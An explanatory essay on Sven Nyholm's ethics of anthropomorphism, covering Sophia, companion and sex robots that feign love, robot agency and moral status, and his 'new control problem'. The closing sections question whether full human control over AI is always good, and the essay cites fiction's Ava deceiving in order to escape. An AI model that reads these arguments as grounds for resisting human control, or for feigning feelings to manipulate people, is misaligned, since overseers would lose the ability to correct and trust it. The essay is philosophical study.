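# Sven Nyholm on Anthropomorphism: The Ethics of Seeing Minds in Robots and Chatbots

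## Why people see minds in machines, and why Nyholm thinks it matters

Sven Nyholm is professor of the ethics of artificial intelligence at LMU Munich and a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning. Since the late 2010s he has argued that people readily attribute minds to machines, and that this habit raises ethical questions even if the machines have no minds.

Seeing minds in machines is a form of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as thoughts and feelings, to things that are not human. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, give the example of a child who says that her teddy bear is sad. A robot, on the usual definition, is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task, so a robot vacuum cleaner counts. A social robot, whatever its shape, is designed to interact with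 people in interpersonal ways. A well-known example is Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to people in a way that some people find soothing. A humanoid robot is designed to look and behave like a human being. A chatbot is a program, without a body, that converses in text or speech. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a system that produces text by computing which words are likely to come next.

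Worry about anthropomorphism is older than any of these machines. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli (2026) write in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the British neurologist Sir Geoffrey Jefferson feared, in a 1949 essay, that people would anthropomorphise a machine if it could produce text that sounded human.

### Sophia

Nyholm's book *Humans and Robots: Ethics, Agency, and Anthropomorphism* (2020) begins with Sophia, a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics modelled on the actress Audrey Hepburn. In October 2017, ahead of an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi officials granted it honorary citizenship. According to *Saudi Arabia Grants Citizenship to Robot* (Sigfusson, 2017), Sophia was the first robot to receive citizenship anywhere. One of its lines in an interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin was that it felt positive most of the time. Sophia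 also appeared on *The Tonight Show* and at the United Nations.

Critics objected in the same week. Sharma and Cianciolo (2017), in *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, wrote that artificial intelligence is a technology and a platform, not an individual or a sentient being. A year later, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) took up the charge of deception in *Mama Mia It's Sophia*, where he asked whether critics of this celebrity "show robot" were merely jealous or had noticed a real misrepresentation of AI to the public and to policymakers. Their main complaint was that Sophia's presenters made its artificial intelligence look far more advanced than it was. Others resented the honour itself. Saudi women scorned a female robot that, unlike them, needed no male guardian and did not have to cover its head, according to a press report quoted in HackerNoon's *What do Sophia the robot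 and Miss Piggy have in common*.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, an invited speaker at a conference in Mauritius, protested when the organisers announced the robot Sophia as if it were a human participant (Bryson, 2018, *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically*). In 2025, Bryson wrote a similar pair of letters about Diella, the AI system that Albania had named "Minister of State for AI", and reported a good outcome both times.

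Sophia's citizenship is weak evidence about psychology, because the officials who granted it need not have believed anything about Sophia's mind. Smith (2023), in *Animism and Philosophy of Religion*, calls it a public relations gimmick. Smith also notes that in the year Sophia became a citizen, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, prompted by indigenous beliefs and without anyone supposing that the river resembled a human being. Legal standing for something non-human therefore does not prove anthropomorphism. Sophia's appeal, however, lay entirely in its resemblance to a human, since a gimmick of this kind works only on an audience that already responds to a face and a voice.

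### Four features of the human mind

Nyholm traces that response to features of human psychology. He names four that complicate how people deal with robots and AI: mind-reading, dual processing, tribalism and, "for lack of a better term", laziness (listed in Durt's 2022 review of *Humans and Robots*).

Mind-reading here means explaining behaviour by attributing mental states to whoever or whatever produced it. People do this with one another all the time (she is looking for her keys, he wants to leave), and Nyholm argues that they do the same with animals and robots. Experimental psychologists had found the tendency long before social robots existed. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported that people see social meaning in the movements of simple geometric figures. In 2000 Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon described how people treat computers as social actors. Later work, which Nyholm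 and colleagues summarise, suggests that a body, physical movement and humanlike gestures strengthen the effect.

A related difficulty is the problem of other minds. Nobody observes another person's thoughts directly, so everyone has to infer them. Nyholm discussed this problem as it applies to machines in a 2019 commentary on the philosopher John Harris. The inference is less certain with machines, because people can rely on shared biology as well as behaviour when they infer each other's thoughts. With a robot they have little besides its behaviour, which engineers may have designed to make people see a mind in it.

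Dual processing is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive, emotional thinking and slow, deliberate, effortful thinking. Nyholm argues that the two can produce conflicting judgments about the same robot. A person may immediately feel that they are meeting somebody, conclude on reflection that nobody is there, and still have the feeling afterward.

Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO are a recurring example in the literature. AIBO could wag its tail and dance, and later models could speak. In 2014 Sony announced that it would stop supporting updates to older models, and some owners took this to mean that their pets would die. In Japan, people held funerals for the robots. Owners who relied on Sony for updates can hardly have mistaken AIBO for an animal, yet some grieved as they might have for one. Nyholm and colleagues describe a general pattern in which people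 perceive social robots as alive in some sense while knowing that they are not.

The funerals are consistent with that description but don't prove it. People can hold a ceremony out of attachment to an object or out of custom, so we can't infer from the ceremony what they believed the object to be. Culture may also matter. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi reports that some anthropologists explain the Japanese acceptance of robots by an "animist unconscious", a readiness to attribute life to man-made things. If they are right, the AIBO owners' behavior is better evidence about one tradition than about human minds in general.

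David Hume would have agreed with the general explanation. He held in the eighteenth century that people everywhere conceive of other beings as like themselves, and see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, unless experience and reflection correct them. Nyholm's use of dual processing gives less reason to hope for this correction, since reflection may correct the belief without changing the response.

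Nyholm connected this older debate to robotics in a 2023 chapter, "Robotic Animism: The Ethics of Attributing Minds and Personality to Robots with Artificial Intelligence", in the volume that Smith edited. According to Smith, the chapter asks whether we should be animists about robots. Scholars of religion disagree about animism itself. Some, following the anthropologist E. B. Tylor, treat it as a belief in spirits, which modern readers mostly regard as a mistake. Others, following Irving Hallowell, treat it as a way of accepting some non-humans as persons, which is harder to call false. Robot ethicists are similarly divided. Some think it is a category mistake to treat a robot as humanlike in any way, while the philosopher Janina Loh considers the readiness to treat one as a friend a "capability" rather than a shortcoming.

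Nyholm says much less in the book about the remaining two features, tribalism and laziness. He uses "tribalism" to mean the tendency, which the psychologist Joshua Greene describes, to sort people into an in-group and an out-group. Laziness is the tendency to save energy and resources wherever possible. Nyholm borrowed the word from the engineer René van de Molengraft, who had spoken of "lazy robots", and applied it to people. People save effort in ways that robots do not, and the resulting differences in behaviour can make it harder for them to work together.

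### The adaptation argument

From these features Nyholm builds what he calls his overarching argument. As Durt reconstructs it, the steps are these:

1. Human minds, and human ethical and legal frameworks, developed long before there were any robots or AI.
2. Those minds and frameworks are bad, or at least not ideal, for dealing with robots and AI.
3. This lack of fit can harm people or put them at risk.
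4. So, for our own sake, we must either adapt robots and AI to human minds or adapt human minds to robots and AI.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people should protect themselves from such risks, which few would dispute. The show notes for *Humans and Robots*, a 2020 episode of the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast with Nyholm, describe the worry as a "normative mismatch" between humans and robots.

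Legal definitions of an agent illustrate the second premise. In a review of the book, Morales (2023) explains that these definitions usually require free and spontaneous action, which robots do not seem capable of. A court applying such a definition to a self-driving car accident may conclude that the car did nothing, and then struggle to describe what happened.

Where self-driving cars share the road with ordinary ones, Nyholm would have people adapt to the machines. Sand (2020), in another review of the book, reports that he defends compulsory speed regulation in ordinary cars. With humanoid robots, Nyholm would mostly have the machines adapt to people, and he advises against building them without some clear and morally significant benefit.

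Durt accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument doesn't need its first premise. If our minds and laws are poorly suited to dealing with robots, and this can hurt us, then we have reason to act regardless of how the mismatch arose. Sand similarly suggests that the challenges robots pose to present ethics and law are obvious enough to convince most readers without debatable claims about human nature.

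The objection is logically sound, but the history could still help to choose between the two branches. Nyholm and colleagues call anthropomorphism an evolutionary adaptation. If that is right, information alone is unlikely to remove it, and designers would be wrong to rely on users to know better. But Nyholm does not develop the premise this way. He writes that the exact details of how our minds evolved "do not matter greatly", and Durt is disappointed that the book never explains how our evolutionary past produced the distortions that Nyholm diagnoses. The premise also groups minds with laws, although a parliament can change a law within a year but cannot change people's reflexes.

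Durt's second complaint is that tribalism and laziness contribute little to the argument. After introducing tribalism, the book mentions it only once more, in a remark that Sophia seems to be awakening it, and doesn't explain how it distorts people's dealings with robots or what anyone should do about that. Morales reads all four features as sources of anthropomorphism, and laziness might be one, since using a ready-made human explanation takes less effort than finding out how a machine works. But on Durt's reading, laziness explains why people and robots act differently, which is a problem of coordination rather than mistaken attribution. The argument would lose little if Nyholm dropped both features and kept the other two. Mind-reading has a whole chapter and a body of experiments behind it, and dual processing explains why people do it even when they know better.

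The third and most fundamental complaint is that the conclusion is too general. Nearly every technology requires some adjustment from its users, so the conclusion is safe because it excludes so little. Durt argues that how people should adapt depends on the details. Adapting to a robot need not mean becoming more like one, and may instead mean learning what a particular robot can do.

One of Nyholm's own proposals belongs to both branches of the argument. In 2017, he and the philosopher Lily Frank suggested that social robots might carry warning systems to alert people to each robot's particular capabilities. Such a warning changes the machine in order to change the person's expectations. The argument's general premises therefore do not settle who should adjust and who should bear the burden, so these questions have to be answered separately for each robot.

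### An agency of their own kind

Nyholm is reluctant to deny that robots act, but he does not think a robot needs a mind like ours to do so. Robots can initiate actions, pursue goals and operate with what he calls functional autonomy. Morales reads him as holding that an agent's nature determines what it can do, so robots have their own kind of agency rather than a weaker version of ours. People should in principle hold it to different standards from human agency.

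Nyholm treats robot minds in the same way. He does not rule them out, but he resists attributing humanlike minds to robots and denies that robots can be moral agents. He holds that, whatever goes on inside a robot, "the inner life of a robot is robotic in nature", and that nobody should confuse it with that of a human or any other animal. With this phrase he mainly warns against that confusion, and he describes very little of what a robotic inner life would be like.

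On this account, people can err either by crediting a robot with desires and intentions it does not have, or by ignoring its role when they work out who is responsible for an accident. Nyholm treats a human and a self-driving car as collaborators, somewhat like a parent and child. He assigns responsibility by asking who supervises the car, who switched it on, who understands how it works and who monitors what it does. Sand finds this part of the book convincing because it does not treat robot agency as all or nothing.

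Sand is less sure about Nyholm's reason for speaking of agency at all. Nyholm calls his position moderate conservatism. He holds that since people will interpret robots as agents anyway, philosophers should look for acceptable ways of doing so. But the only acceptable interpretation of some robots may be that they are not agents, whatever people are inclined to say. Nyholm's position is also in tension with the adaptation argument, in which the same inclination is a weakness. The two are compatible only if talk of agency stays close to what a given machine can do. Nyholm asks for this, which is why he considers cars, weapons and sex robots one by one instead of looking for a definition that covers them all.

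Nyholm describes human beings as having distinctive bodies, brains and minds, along with biological and cultural features. Morales objects that he does not make clear whether robots lack such things in principle or only happened to lack them in 2020. The difference matters little for a self-driving car, which nobody will mistake for a person, but a good deal for humanoid robots, which attract the most anthropomorphism, if they come to resemble people more closely and share more of their culture. Durt adds that the book's definitions of robots and AI are vague and that it omits borderline cases such as chatbots.

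Morales also asks what follows from seeing agency in a robot. If people only attribute agency to it, meaning they say it has a certain capacity, then nothing follows about how to treat it. Yet Nyholm suggests that people may have to treat humanoid robots with some respect. Morales takes him to mean that the robots' agency calls for this respect, and replies that this goes beyond attribution to recognition, which brings obligations. Sand instead takes the respect to be for humanity's sake, not the robot's, on a principle from Kant. Sand's reading fits the rest of the book better because it lets Nyholm treat a robot as an agent without owing it anything for being one.

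Nyholm returned to agency in the opening chapter of the 2026 volume, on whether to define artificial intelligence by it. As Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise the exchange, philosophers often use "agency" to mean an ability to act, make decisions and engage in practical reasoning. Nyholm argues that on some such accounts it remains an open question whether AI systems are agents of a philosophically interesting kind, so AI should be defined in other terms. The philosopher Luciano Floridi replies in the next chapter that agency belongs at the centre of the definition, because AI has separated it from intelligence. In his view, these systems act without anything comparable to humanlike intelligence.

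Floridi and Nyholm are closer than the format suggests, because both refuse to infer a humanlike mind from capable behaviour. Floridi does this by requiring less for agency, and Nyholm by leaving the question open. Nyholm's approach has a practical advantage for studying anthropomorphism. If every AI system were an agent by definition, the word would apply to a spam filter as much as to Sophia, and it could no longer help anyone judge whether they were wrong to see agency in a particular system.

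## Robots designed to seem loving: exploitation, deception and lost relationships

Companies that make sex robots and companion robots have a commercial reason to want people to see more in a machine than is there. In *Robots, Love, and Sex*, Sullins (2012) discussed engineers who program machines to mimic and manipulate human emotions so that users will respond with love, and argued that ethics should play a part in the design. In their 2019 paper "It Loves Me, It Loves Me Not", Nyholm and Lily Frank ask whether it is wrong to try to build robots that appear to love their users.

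### How designers invite attachment

Developers of sex robots give them a range of facial expressions, skin that resembles human skin and a vocabulary large enough for many kinds of conversation. Matt McMullen, who created the sex robot Harmony, has said in interviews that it simulates human emotions and that buyers can adjust it to their tastes. An earlier sex robot, Roxxxy, came with five ready-made personalities. Its manufacturer advertised it as having emotions, according to Loh and Loh (2023) in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*.

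Nyholm and Frank expect such designs to have some success because people anthropomorphise. They think users will attribute to the robot mental states it does not have, and that some will develop strong feelings for it. In a chapter on what they call "emotional embodiment" in the Lohs' volume, Friedman, Nyholm and Frank add that people associate romantic feelings with the human body, so a robot with a human form and face evokes these feelings more readily than, say, a headless purple one with tentacles. They cite a 2009 study in which Laurel Riek and colleagues found that people empathise more with a robot the more humanoid it looks. But the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argued in the same year that a robot should not resemble a human too closely if it is to elicit empathy.

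Some people respond as the designers hope. The 2019 documentary *Hi, AI* follows Chuck, a Texan who tries to have a romantic relationship with Harmony and sits down with it for coffee in the morning. People can also become attached to things that lack a human shape or advanced technology. Inquirer Technology's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* (2019) describes how Christal White was sad when the Jibo robot in her home office "died". A man who calls himself Davecat says he has been married to a doll for more than twenty years.

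Such cases show that some owners become attached to their robots, but not how common this is, since film-makers and reporters look for striking owners. *Intimacy capitalism* (net.wars, 2026) describes a contrasting case, a researcher in Japan who has three Pepper robots at home and answered "No" when asked whether she missed them while she was away.

### A robot that tells its owner "I love you"

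Suppose a widower who lives alone buys a humanoid companion robot. He talks to it most evenings, and after a few weeks it starts telling him "I love you". Nyholm and Frank worry that the designers of robots like this one may be exploiting his emotional vulnerability, that the robot may deceive him, and that the relationship may keep him from more meaningful ones with other people.

The concern about vulnerability is that the company makes money from the widower's wish for affection. This can be wrong even if he believes nothing false. He may know that the robot feels nothing and still pay for an upgrade he can't afford, because he can't bear to lose the voice. Profiting from a need isn't exploitation in itself, since bakers profit from hunger. The charge of exploitation is stronger if the design deepens the need, or if the company uses his attachment to get him to accept terms he would otherwise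 refuse.

Becoming attached to a robot creates a new vulnerability, even in people who were content before. According to net.wars, Kate Devlin, who has written a book on sex robots, says that people in relationships with AI are often not lonely or isolated, and that some are happily married. This counts against the idea that firms are preying on the desperate.

The worry about deception is that the robot says "I love you" without feeling love. In a 2006 paper on aged care, Robert and Linda Sparrow appealed to a duty to see the world as it is, which makes it wrong to deceive others or to let oneself be deceived. On this view, the widower is also at fault if he plays along, which seems harsh.

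Aimee van Wynsberghe finds the deception in the exchange of affection rather than in any one statement. A robot that responds affectionately appears to reciprocate, which makes people accept it more readily, but in her view no robot can truly reciprocate. Her version fits the widower better, because he may respond to the robot every evening as he would to someone who loved him, without ever believing that it does. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether an impression can deceive a person who does not believe it. Dual processing makes such a case possible, since the quick response can continue after slower judgment has rejected the impression.

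The concern about lost relationships arises because the widower has limited time. Friedman, Nyholm and Frank call this an opportunity cost argument, because someone who uses up his emotions on a robot may miss richer relationships with people. The argument assumes that relationships between humans are more valuable than relationships with robots. Critics of care robots defend this assumption on health grounds, since human contact reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. Friedman has also given it a moral basis in Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through interdependent relationships that show qualities such as solidarity. She argues that nobody can have such a relationship with a robot, so a person whose robots crowd out other people has fewer chances to become good.

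The argument also assumes that robots displace people, and the evidence for that is thin. Nyholm and colleagues point to men in Japan who showed less interest in human partners because they could have a "virtual girlfriend". But these men may have turned to virtual girlfriends because they had already lost interest in dating. If the widower would otherwise sit alone, the robot doesn't replace anyone, and it might even help him spend time with people again. The philosopher Neil McArthur has suggested that survivors of sexual abuse could use robots to become comfortable with intimacy again. Chuck, who had suffered such abuse as a child, eventually decided that a relationship with Harmony was not for him.

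Misselhorn has a criticism that does not depend on displacement. In one scene of *Hi, AI*, Chuck tells Harmony about the abuse, and Harmony cannot respond with the emotions that a human partner would show. Misselhorn argues that Chuck is treating himself as a thing, as if he did not need recognition from another human being. The widower would be doing the same if he told his robot about his wife's death. This criticism seems too strong, because people confide in diaries and talk to photographs of the dead without treating themselves as things. Unlike a diary or a photograph, Harmony answers, and the answer may leave a person feeling understood when nobody has understood him. But then the problem is the false response, so the objection is again about deception.

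Nyholm and Frank want developers to treat the three concerns as constraints on design, not as reasons to give up. Their joint work from 2017 suggests two ways to respect these constraints. Developers could try to build a robot capable of love, so that its loving appearance would no longer be false, or they could make the robot's limits plain to its users.

### What mutual love would require

Nyholm and Frank (2017), in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, wrote a "job description" for a robot that could take part in mutual love. They based it on three ideas from the philosophy of love, which Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021) later explained in *The Technological Future of Love*. The widower's robot does badly on all three.

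- Lovers are a good match. They share values, interests and tastes, sometimes to the point of feeling made for each other. The company really did make the robot for customers like the widower, but the robot has no values or interests of its own for him to match.
- Lovers value each other as particular people and would not trade each other in for someone better. In the 2013 film *Her*, a man falls in love with an operating system and is bitterly disappointed to learn that it has similar relationships with thousands of others. The widower's robot would profess love to whoever bought it.
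- Lovers commit themselves to each other and mean to stay together when things go badly. The robot will certainly stay, but only because it cannot leave.

Nyholm and Frank relate these ideas to the agency and free will that people attribute to human partners. Loving behaviour does not guarantee any of this. An actor can speak the lines and look the part without loving anybody. In the film *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava convinces a programmer that it has romantic feelings for him, and he comes to feel the same, but Ava is manipulating him in order to escape from a research facility. Nyholm has put the point more simply in interviews about *Humans and Robots*. People care about what others think, and robots, which have no emotions, cannot create that kind of intimacy, according to Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?*

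The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people have only behaviour to go on when judging other human beings. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves like a human, people should treat it as having the same moral status as a human. Applied to love, his argument concerns the evidence for love, not what love is. A woman whose husband has faked affection perfectly for thirty years had excellent evidence that he loved her, but he did not. A robot's behaviour is weaker evidence of love than a human's, because a company chose that behaviour for its effect on the buyer.

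None of the three ideas explicitly requires a lover to be biological, so they do not exclude machines as such. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank conclude that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve, and that nobody is likely to build a sophisticated enough robot soon. Nyholm also told the University of Michigan's Rackham Graduate School that he "wouldn't rule out the possibility" of such love in the future. However, building a robot capable of love is not a very useful way for a commercial developer to respect the constraints, because few companies would want to sell a robot with the free will to reject its buyer.

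### The case for using the tendency

Most social roboticists regard anthropomorphism as an asset. Few people want a robot they find cold or frightening to help them wash or keep them company. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel call anthropomorphism a "fundamental tool" for improving interaction between humans and robots. Kate Darling is more selective and thinks it desirable where it helps the technology do its job.

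Paro, the robot seal, is an example. Loh and Loh explain that people with severe dementia often withdraw from their human carers but open up to animals, and that patients cannot accidentally hurt Paro as they might hurt a live animal. There is little reason to worry about lost relationships for these patients, because they respond to the robot when they do not respond to other people. Exploitation is still a concern, because a robot whose friendly face persuades an old man to accept help with washing could also persuade him to buy something. Darling's condition helps here because applying it means asking what the robot's job is and whom it serves.

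In a different defence, Janina Loh calls the readiness to respond emotionally to robots a capability and values it as part of human diversity, whether or not it has any use. Loh extends the point beyond robots to a woman in Berlin who fell in love with the Berlin Wall and another who says she is in a relationship with a Boeing 737. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there must be something wrong with the widower. But Nyholm and Frank's first two concerns are about what the designers do to him, and a company can exploit a capability as easily as a weakness. Loh's view also leaves open whether a particular attachment will lead him to lose other relationships.

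Other defenders deny that the deception matters. They can point to the baby dolls that carers sometimes give to people with dementia, which can bring back memories of a rewarding role they once had. Ans Tummers-Heemels and colleagues accept such uses but point out that people with dementia may be unable to tell a simulation from reality, and would therefore allow the deception only "sparingly, and with integrity and restraint". The carer also chooses the doll for the patient's sake, whereas the company chose the words "I love you" at least partly for its own benefit, so the deception may still matter even if the words bring comfort.

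Amanda and Noel Sharkey have pointed out that an animal's camouflage is a kind of deception to which nobody objects. But people don't hold animals responsible for their camouflage, whereas designers decide what a robot looks like and says. Make-believe is a closer comparison. Few people call it deceit when parents give children cuddly toys or tell them stories about imaginary characters. The comparison holds for the widower as long as he can stop the game when he wants to, but not for a patient who does not know that it is a game.

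In a 2020 paper on robot deception, Danaher argues that it need not be wrong for a robot to feign a capacity it lacks, but that it is seriously worrying if a robot hides a capacity it has. The widower's robot only feigns a capacity when it professes love, but it would be hiding one if it also secretly recorded his conversations for the company.

Danaher is right that hidden capacities are more dangerous than feigned ones, since people cannot protect themselves against something they do not suspect. But the two kinds of deception often work together. The widower tells the robot his secrets because it seems to love him, which makes the secret recordings more valuable. In *Ex Machina*, too, the robot's feigned love conceals its plan to escape. Even if feigning love were an innocent deception, the company could still take advantage of the widower's attachment, and his friends could still see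 less of him.

### Can a warning work?

The other way to respect the constraints is to warn people clearly about a robot's limits, as Frank and Nyholm suggested in their 2017 paper on consent to sex with robots. Nyholm and colleagues later recommended more work on such warnings. They hope that people who know what a particular robot can do will understand how to approach and treat it, and will struggle somewhat less with the moral questions.

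People can still feel that a machine has a mind even when they know it doesn't, as the mourning AIBO owners seem to have done. Devlin frequently reminds people that "your AI does not love you back", which suggests that one reminder may not be enough, although she may be reminding different people each time.

A warning can still change what people do. If the widower learns that his robot cannot call a doctor, he will keep a telephone by the bed, whatever he feels about the robot. If he learns that it records him, he can decide what to say in front of it. Both warnings give him new information. But he probably already knows that the robot does not love him, and he may go on feeling loved even after a warning.

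A warning cannot help some people, such as a patient with dementia who takes the simulation for reality. It may also protect the company more than the user. In an example that Nyholm and colleagues adapt from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, a care robot gives an elderly woman the wrong advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company refers them to the small print, which says that customers use the robot at their own risk. A warning helps only if it reaches users before they rely on the robot, and preferably before they grow fond of it.

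A company also undermines its own warning if it programs a robot to say "I love you" and then attaches a notice to the contrary. It would do better to remove the line. A less expressive robot is not always worse. Sex robots show a much narrower range of emotion than people do, and van Grunsven and Robbins-van Wynsberghe (2019) suggest in *A Semblance of Aliveness* that this limitation may suit them to some kinds of therapy, for example with people on the autism spectrum. A companion robot could talk with the widower in the evenings and remind him to ring his daughter without telling him that it loves him.

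## Robots that look human: what they represent and who controls them

The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro designed the robot Erica to look like a real woman, though not any particular one. If a visitor to the laboratory slapped Erica, even people who are sure that the robot feels nothing might think the visitor did something wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the slap would be wrong and, if so, whom it would wrong.

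Much of the disagreement is about whether a robot can be a moral patient, a being that people can wrong and therefore owe moral consideration. A moral agent is a being that acts and can answer for what it does. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Luciano Floridi thinks robots can be agents but not patients.

### Can anyone wrong a robot?

Nyholm sorts the debate by four questions from a chapter he and his colleagues wrote on social robots. The most familiar is whether robots can have morally important properties such as sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain). Few philosophers think any existing robot has them, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that future robots could, and that people would then owe them moral consideration. On this view, the visitor has not wronged Erica but would wrong a sentient successor that looked the same.

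Robots might also be able to imitate such properties. Danaher thinks imitation would be enough for moral status, because he would judge a robot's status by its behaviour. Nyholm and colleagues compare his view to an ethical version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its messages from a human's. Carissa Véliz objects that machines without consciousness or feelings are "moral zombies" that nobody can wrong.

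Danaher and Véliz may disagree less than they appear to. Flattery writes in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that Danaher seems to agree that a being's own properties give it moral status, and treats behaviour as the basis for attributing that status. If so, he and Véliz differ mainly about what counts as evidence of moral status. Either way, looking convincingly human does not make Erica a moral patient.

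Robert Sparrow asks what robots, and people's treatment of them, symbolize. A robot needs neither a mind nor convincing behaviour to symbolize something. Sparrow argues that sex with a robot that seems not to consent represents rape, and that this makes it seriously wrong even though the robot has no mind. He also thinks that kicking a robot dog can reflect badly on a person, but that treating a robot well cannot reflect well on anyone. It is hard to see why the two cases differ. If kicking the robot reflects badly on someone because the robot represents a dog, patting it should reflect well on them for the same reason.

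On Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel's "relational" view, whether a robot deserves moral consideration depends on how people relate to it and whether they welcome it into the moral community, not on its properties. They set properties aside partly because philosophers disagree about which ones matter and can't be certain who has them. If the laboratory staff treat Erica as a colleague, the visitor may have wronged Erica after all. One difficulty for this view is that whole societies have wrongly refused to relate to some human beings as persons. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh allows that people can and must criticise differences in moral consideration between societies, but such criticism needs a standard other than the relations themselves.

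Vincent Müller thinks people cannot wrong a social robot any more than they can wrong a pencil or a toaster, though they may wrong an owner who is attached to the robot. On this view, the visitor would owe an apology to Ishiguro but not to Erica.

Joanna Bryson, who objected to Sophia's billing as a conference participant, is more concerned with what people should build. Nyholm and colleagues count Bryson among those who think that robots with feelings and intelligence are possible and would deserve moral consideration. Bryson advises against making such robots and says designers should build only robots that people can use as tools, so that nobody has obligations to them. The title of Bryson's 2010 paper, "Robots Should Be Slaves", is a poor description of this view, because slaves are people and others have obligations to them.

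### What a slap represents

Nyholm's answer is closest to Sparrow's. In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) argues that a robot designed to look and behave like a human being can represent human beings. Some ways of treating the robot can then be ethically problematic because they represent bad ways of treating people, even though representing humans doesn't make the robot a moral patient. His example is violence against lifelike robots, which he thinks glorifies violence against humans.

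The badness here is symbolic, meaning that it comes from what an act or object represents rather than from its effects. Protesters who burn an effigy of a politician don't hurt him, but they express something about him. Still, representing something bad is not always bad. An actor who plays a slave owner does nothing wrong, and an engineer who strikes Erica to test a joint expresses no opinion about hitting women. So besides resemblance, Nyholm's conclusion requires that the person express approval of what the act represents, or at least indifference to it, as the word "glorifies" implies.

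Others argue for treating robots well because of the effects on people. Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals, but that a man who is cruel to them "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kate Darling is the best-known person to apply this reasoning to robots. If regularly mistreating humanlike robots makes people more likely to mistreat humans, they should avoid mistreating the robots. Flattery counts Sparrow, and Nyholm in his 2020 book, among those who defend this argument at least to some extent.

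Unlike Darling's argument, Nyholm's symbolic argument does not depend on evidence that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people. It applies even if the visitor slaps Erica once, in private, and is kind to everyone for the rest of his life. But no experiment can settle what a slap represents, so it is difficult to persuade someone who sees only a man hitting a machine.

Morales reads the 2020 book as saying that humanoid robots deserve respect because of their agency. Taken literally, this conflicts with the symbolic argument. If agency were the reason, a self-driving car would deserve respect too, since Nyholm regards it as an agent of a kind, and a humanoid robot would stop deserving respect when it broke down. If representation is the reason, a broken humanoid robot still deserves respect and a self-driving car doesn't. The two views are compatible only if agency matters because it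 makes a robot more like a person, as a robot that moves and talks by itself resembles a person more than a shop-window dummy does.

Nyholm's 2022 paper supports this second interpretation. He writes that the wrong would not be done to the robots themselves, and for the symbolic view he cites the chapter of the book that Morales has in mind. Sand, who also reads the chapter this way, was dissatisfied with it. The book says only that Kant's formula of humanity, which tells people never to treat humanity merely as a means, "could" require respect for robots, and it gives non-Kantians little reason to accept the formula. The 2022 argument does not need the formula, but it is no less tentative. Nyholm says that controlling a robot that symbolizes a person may be bad, or at the very least "in poor taste".

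### The new control problem

Writers on AI usually worry that people will lose control of it. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, and Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have since written books about the danger. Nyholm notices that these writers treat more control as if it were always better. His "new control problem" is the question of when complete human control over robots and AI is unambiguously good, and when wanting it is ethically problematic.

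Nyholm describes control as having several dimensions. A person has more control over a thing the more reliably it behaves as she wishes, the better she understands and can monitor it, and the more easily she can steer, change or stop it. Her control is greatest when she has all of these fully and in every circumstance. Usually several people each have some control.

More control can even be dangerous. In an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a passenger on a highway tells a self-driving car to stop, and the car obeys at once and causes a crash. Nyholm's main argument, however, concerns control that is good or bad in itself:

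1. Self-control is good in itself, or part of things that are.
2. Controlling another person is bad in itself.
3. Control over an AI system can be a form of self-control, or it can be or represent control over a person.
4. So control over AI may be good in itself in some cases and bad in itself in others.
5. If a robot is or represents a person, it may be unsafe not to control it and morally problematic to control it.

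Nyholm relies on a long tradition for the first step. The Stoics are associated with the view that self-control is part of virtue, and Kant included it in a person's "inner worth". People also admire the gymnast Simone Biles for her control over her own body, apart from any use it has. But Kant added that self-control is good without qualification only when a good will goes with it, so a burglar is not a better person for having steady nerves.

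Nyholm connects self-control with AI by suggesting that people sometimes act through an AI system, so that the system's goals are really theirs. A hospital that pursues its aims through such a system would be exercising self-control, as an organisation, by keeping the system in check. Someone who loses control of such a system would be a little like a drunk driver who loses control of a car.

This part of the argument is too favourable to organisations. Suppose a company has perfect control over software that monitors its warehouse staff and tells them when to take breaks. On Nyholm's account, the company may be showing admirable self-control, but it is also controlling other people. Treating an AI system as an extension of its user doesn't show that control over it is unambiguously good, because much depends on what the user does with it.

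### The Tesla Bot and Erica

The dilemma in the last step is easiest to see with two robots. In August 2021 Elon Musk presented plans for the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that would take over boring and repetitive work. Musk, who has long worried about losing control of AI, said that it would be friendly and that a person could overpower or outrun it. It had no face or clear personality. Nyholm and colleagues compare the plan to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, artificial humans work in a factory and eventually want their freedom.

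People can easily treat a faceless machine as a tool, so complete control over the Tesla Bot represents little of concern. If Erica had the same restrictions, its owner would have a machine that looks like a woman and cannot refuse him, fight him off or run away. Erica is no more capable of suffering than the Tesla Bot, but the limits that made the Tesla Bot reassuring look sinister in Erica. If the manufacturer removes those limits, however, the owner may have a strong, fast machine in the house that he can't stop.

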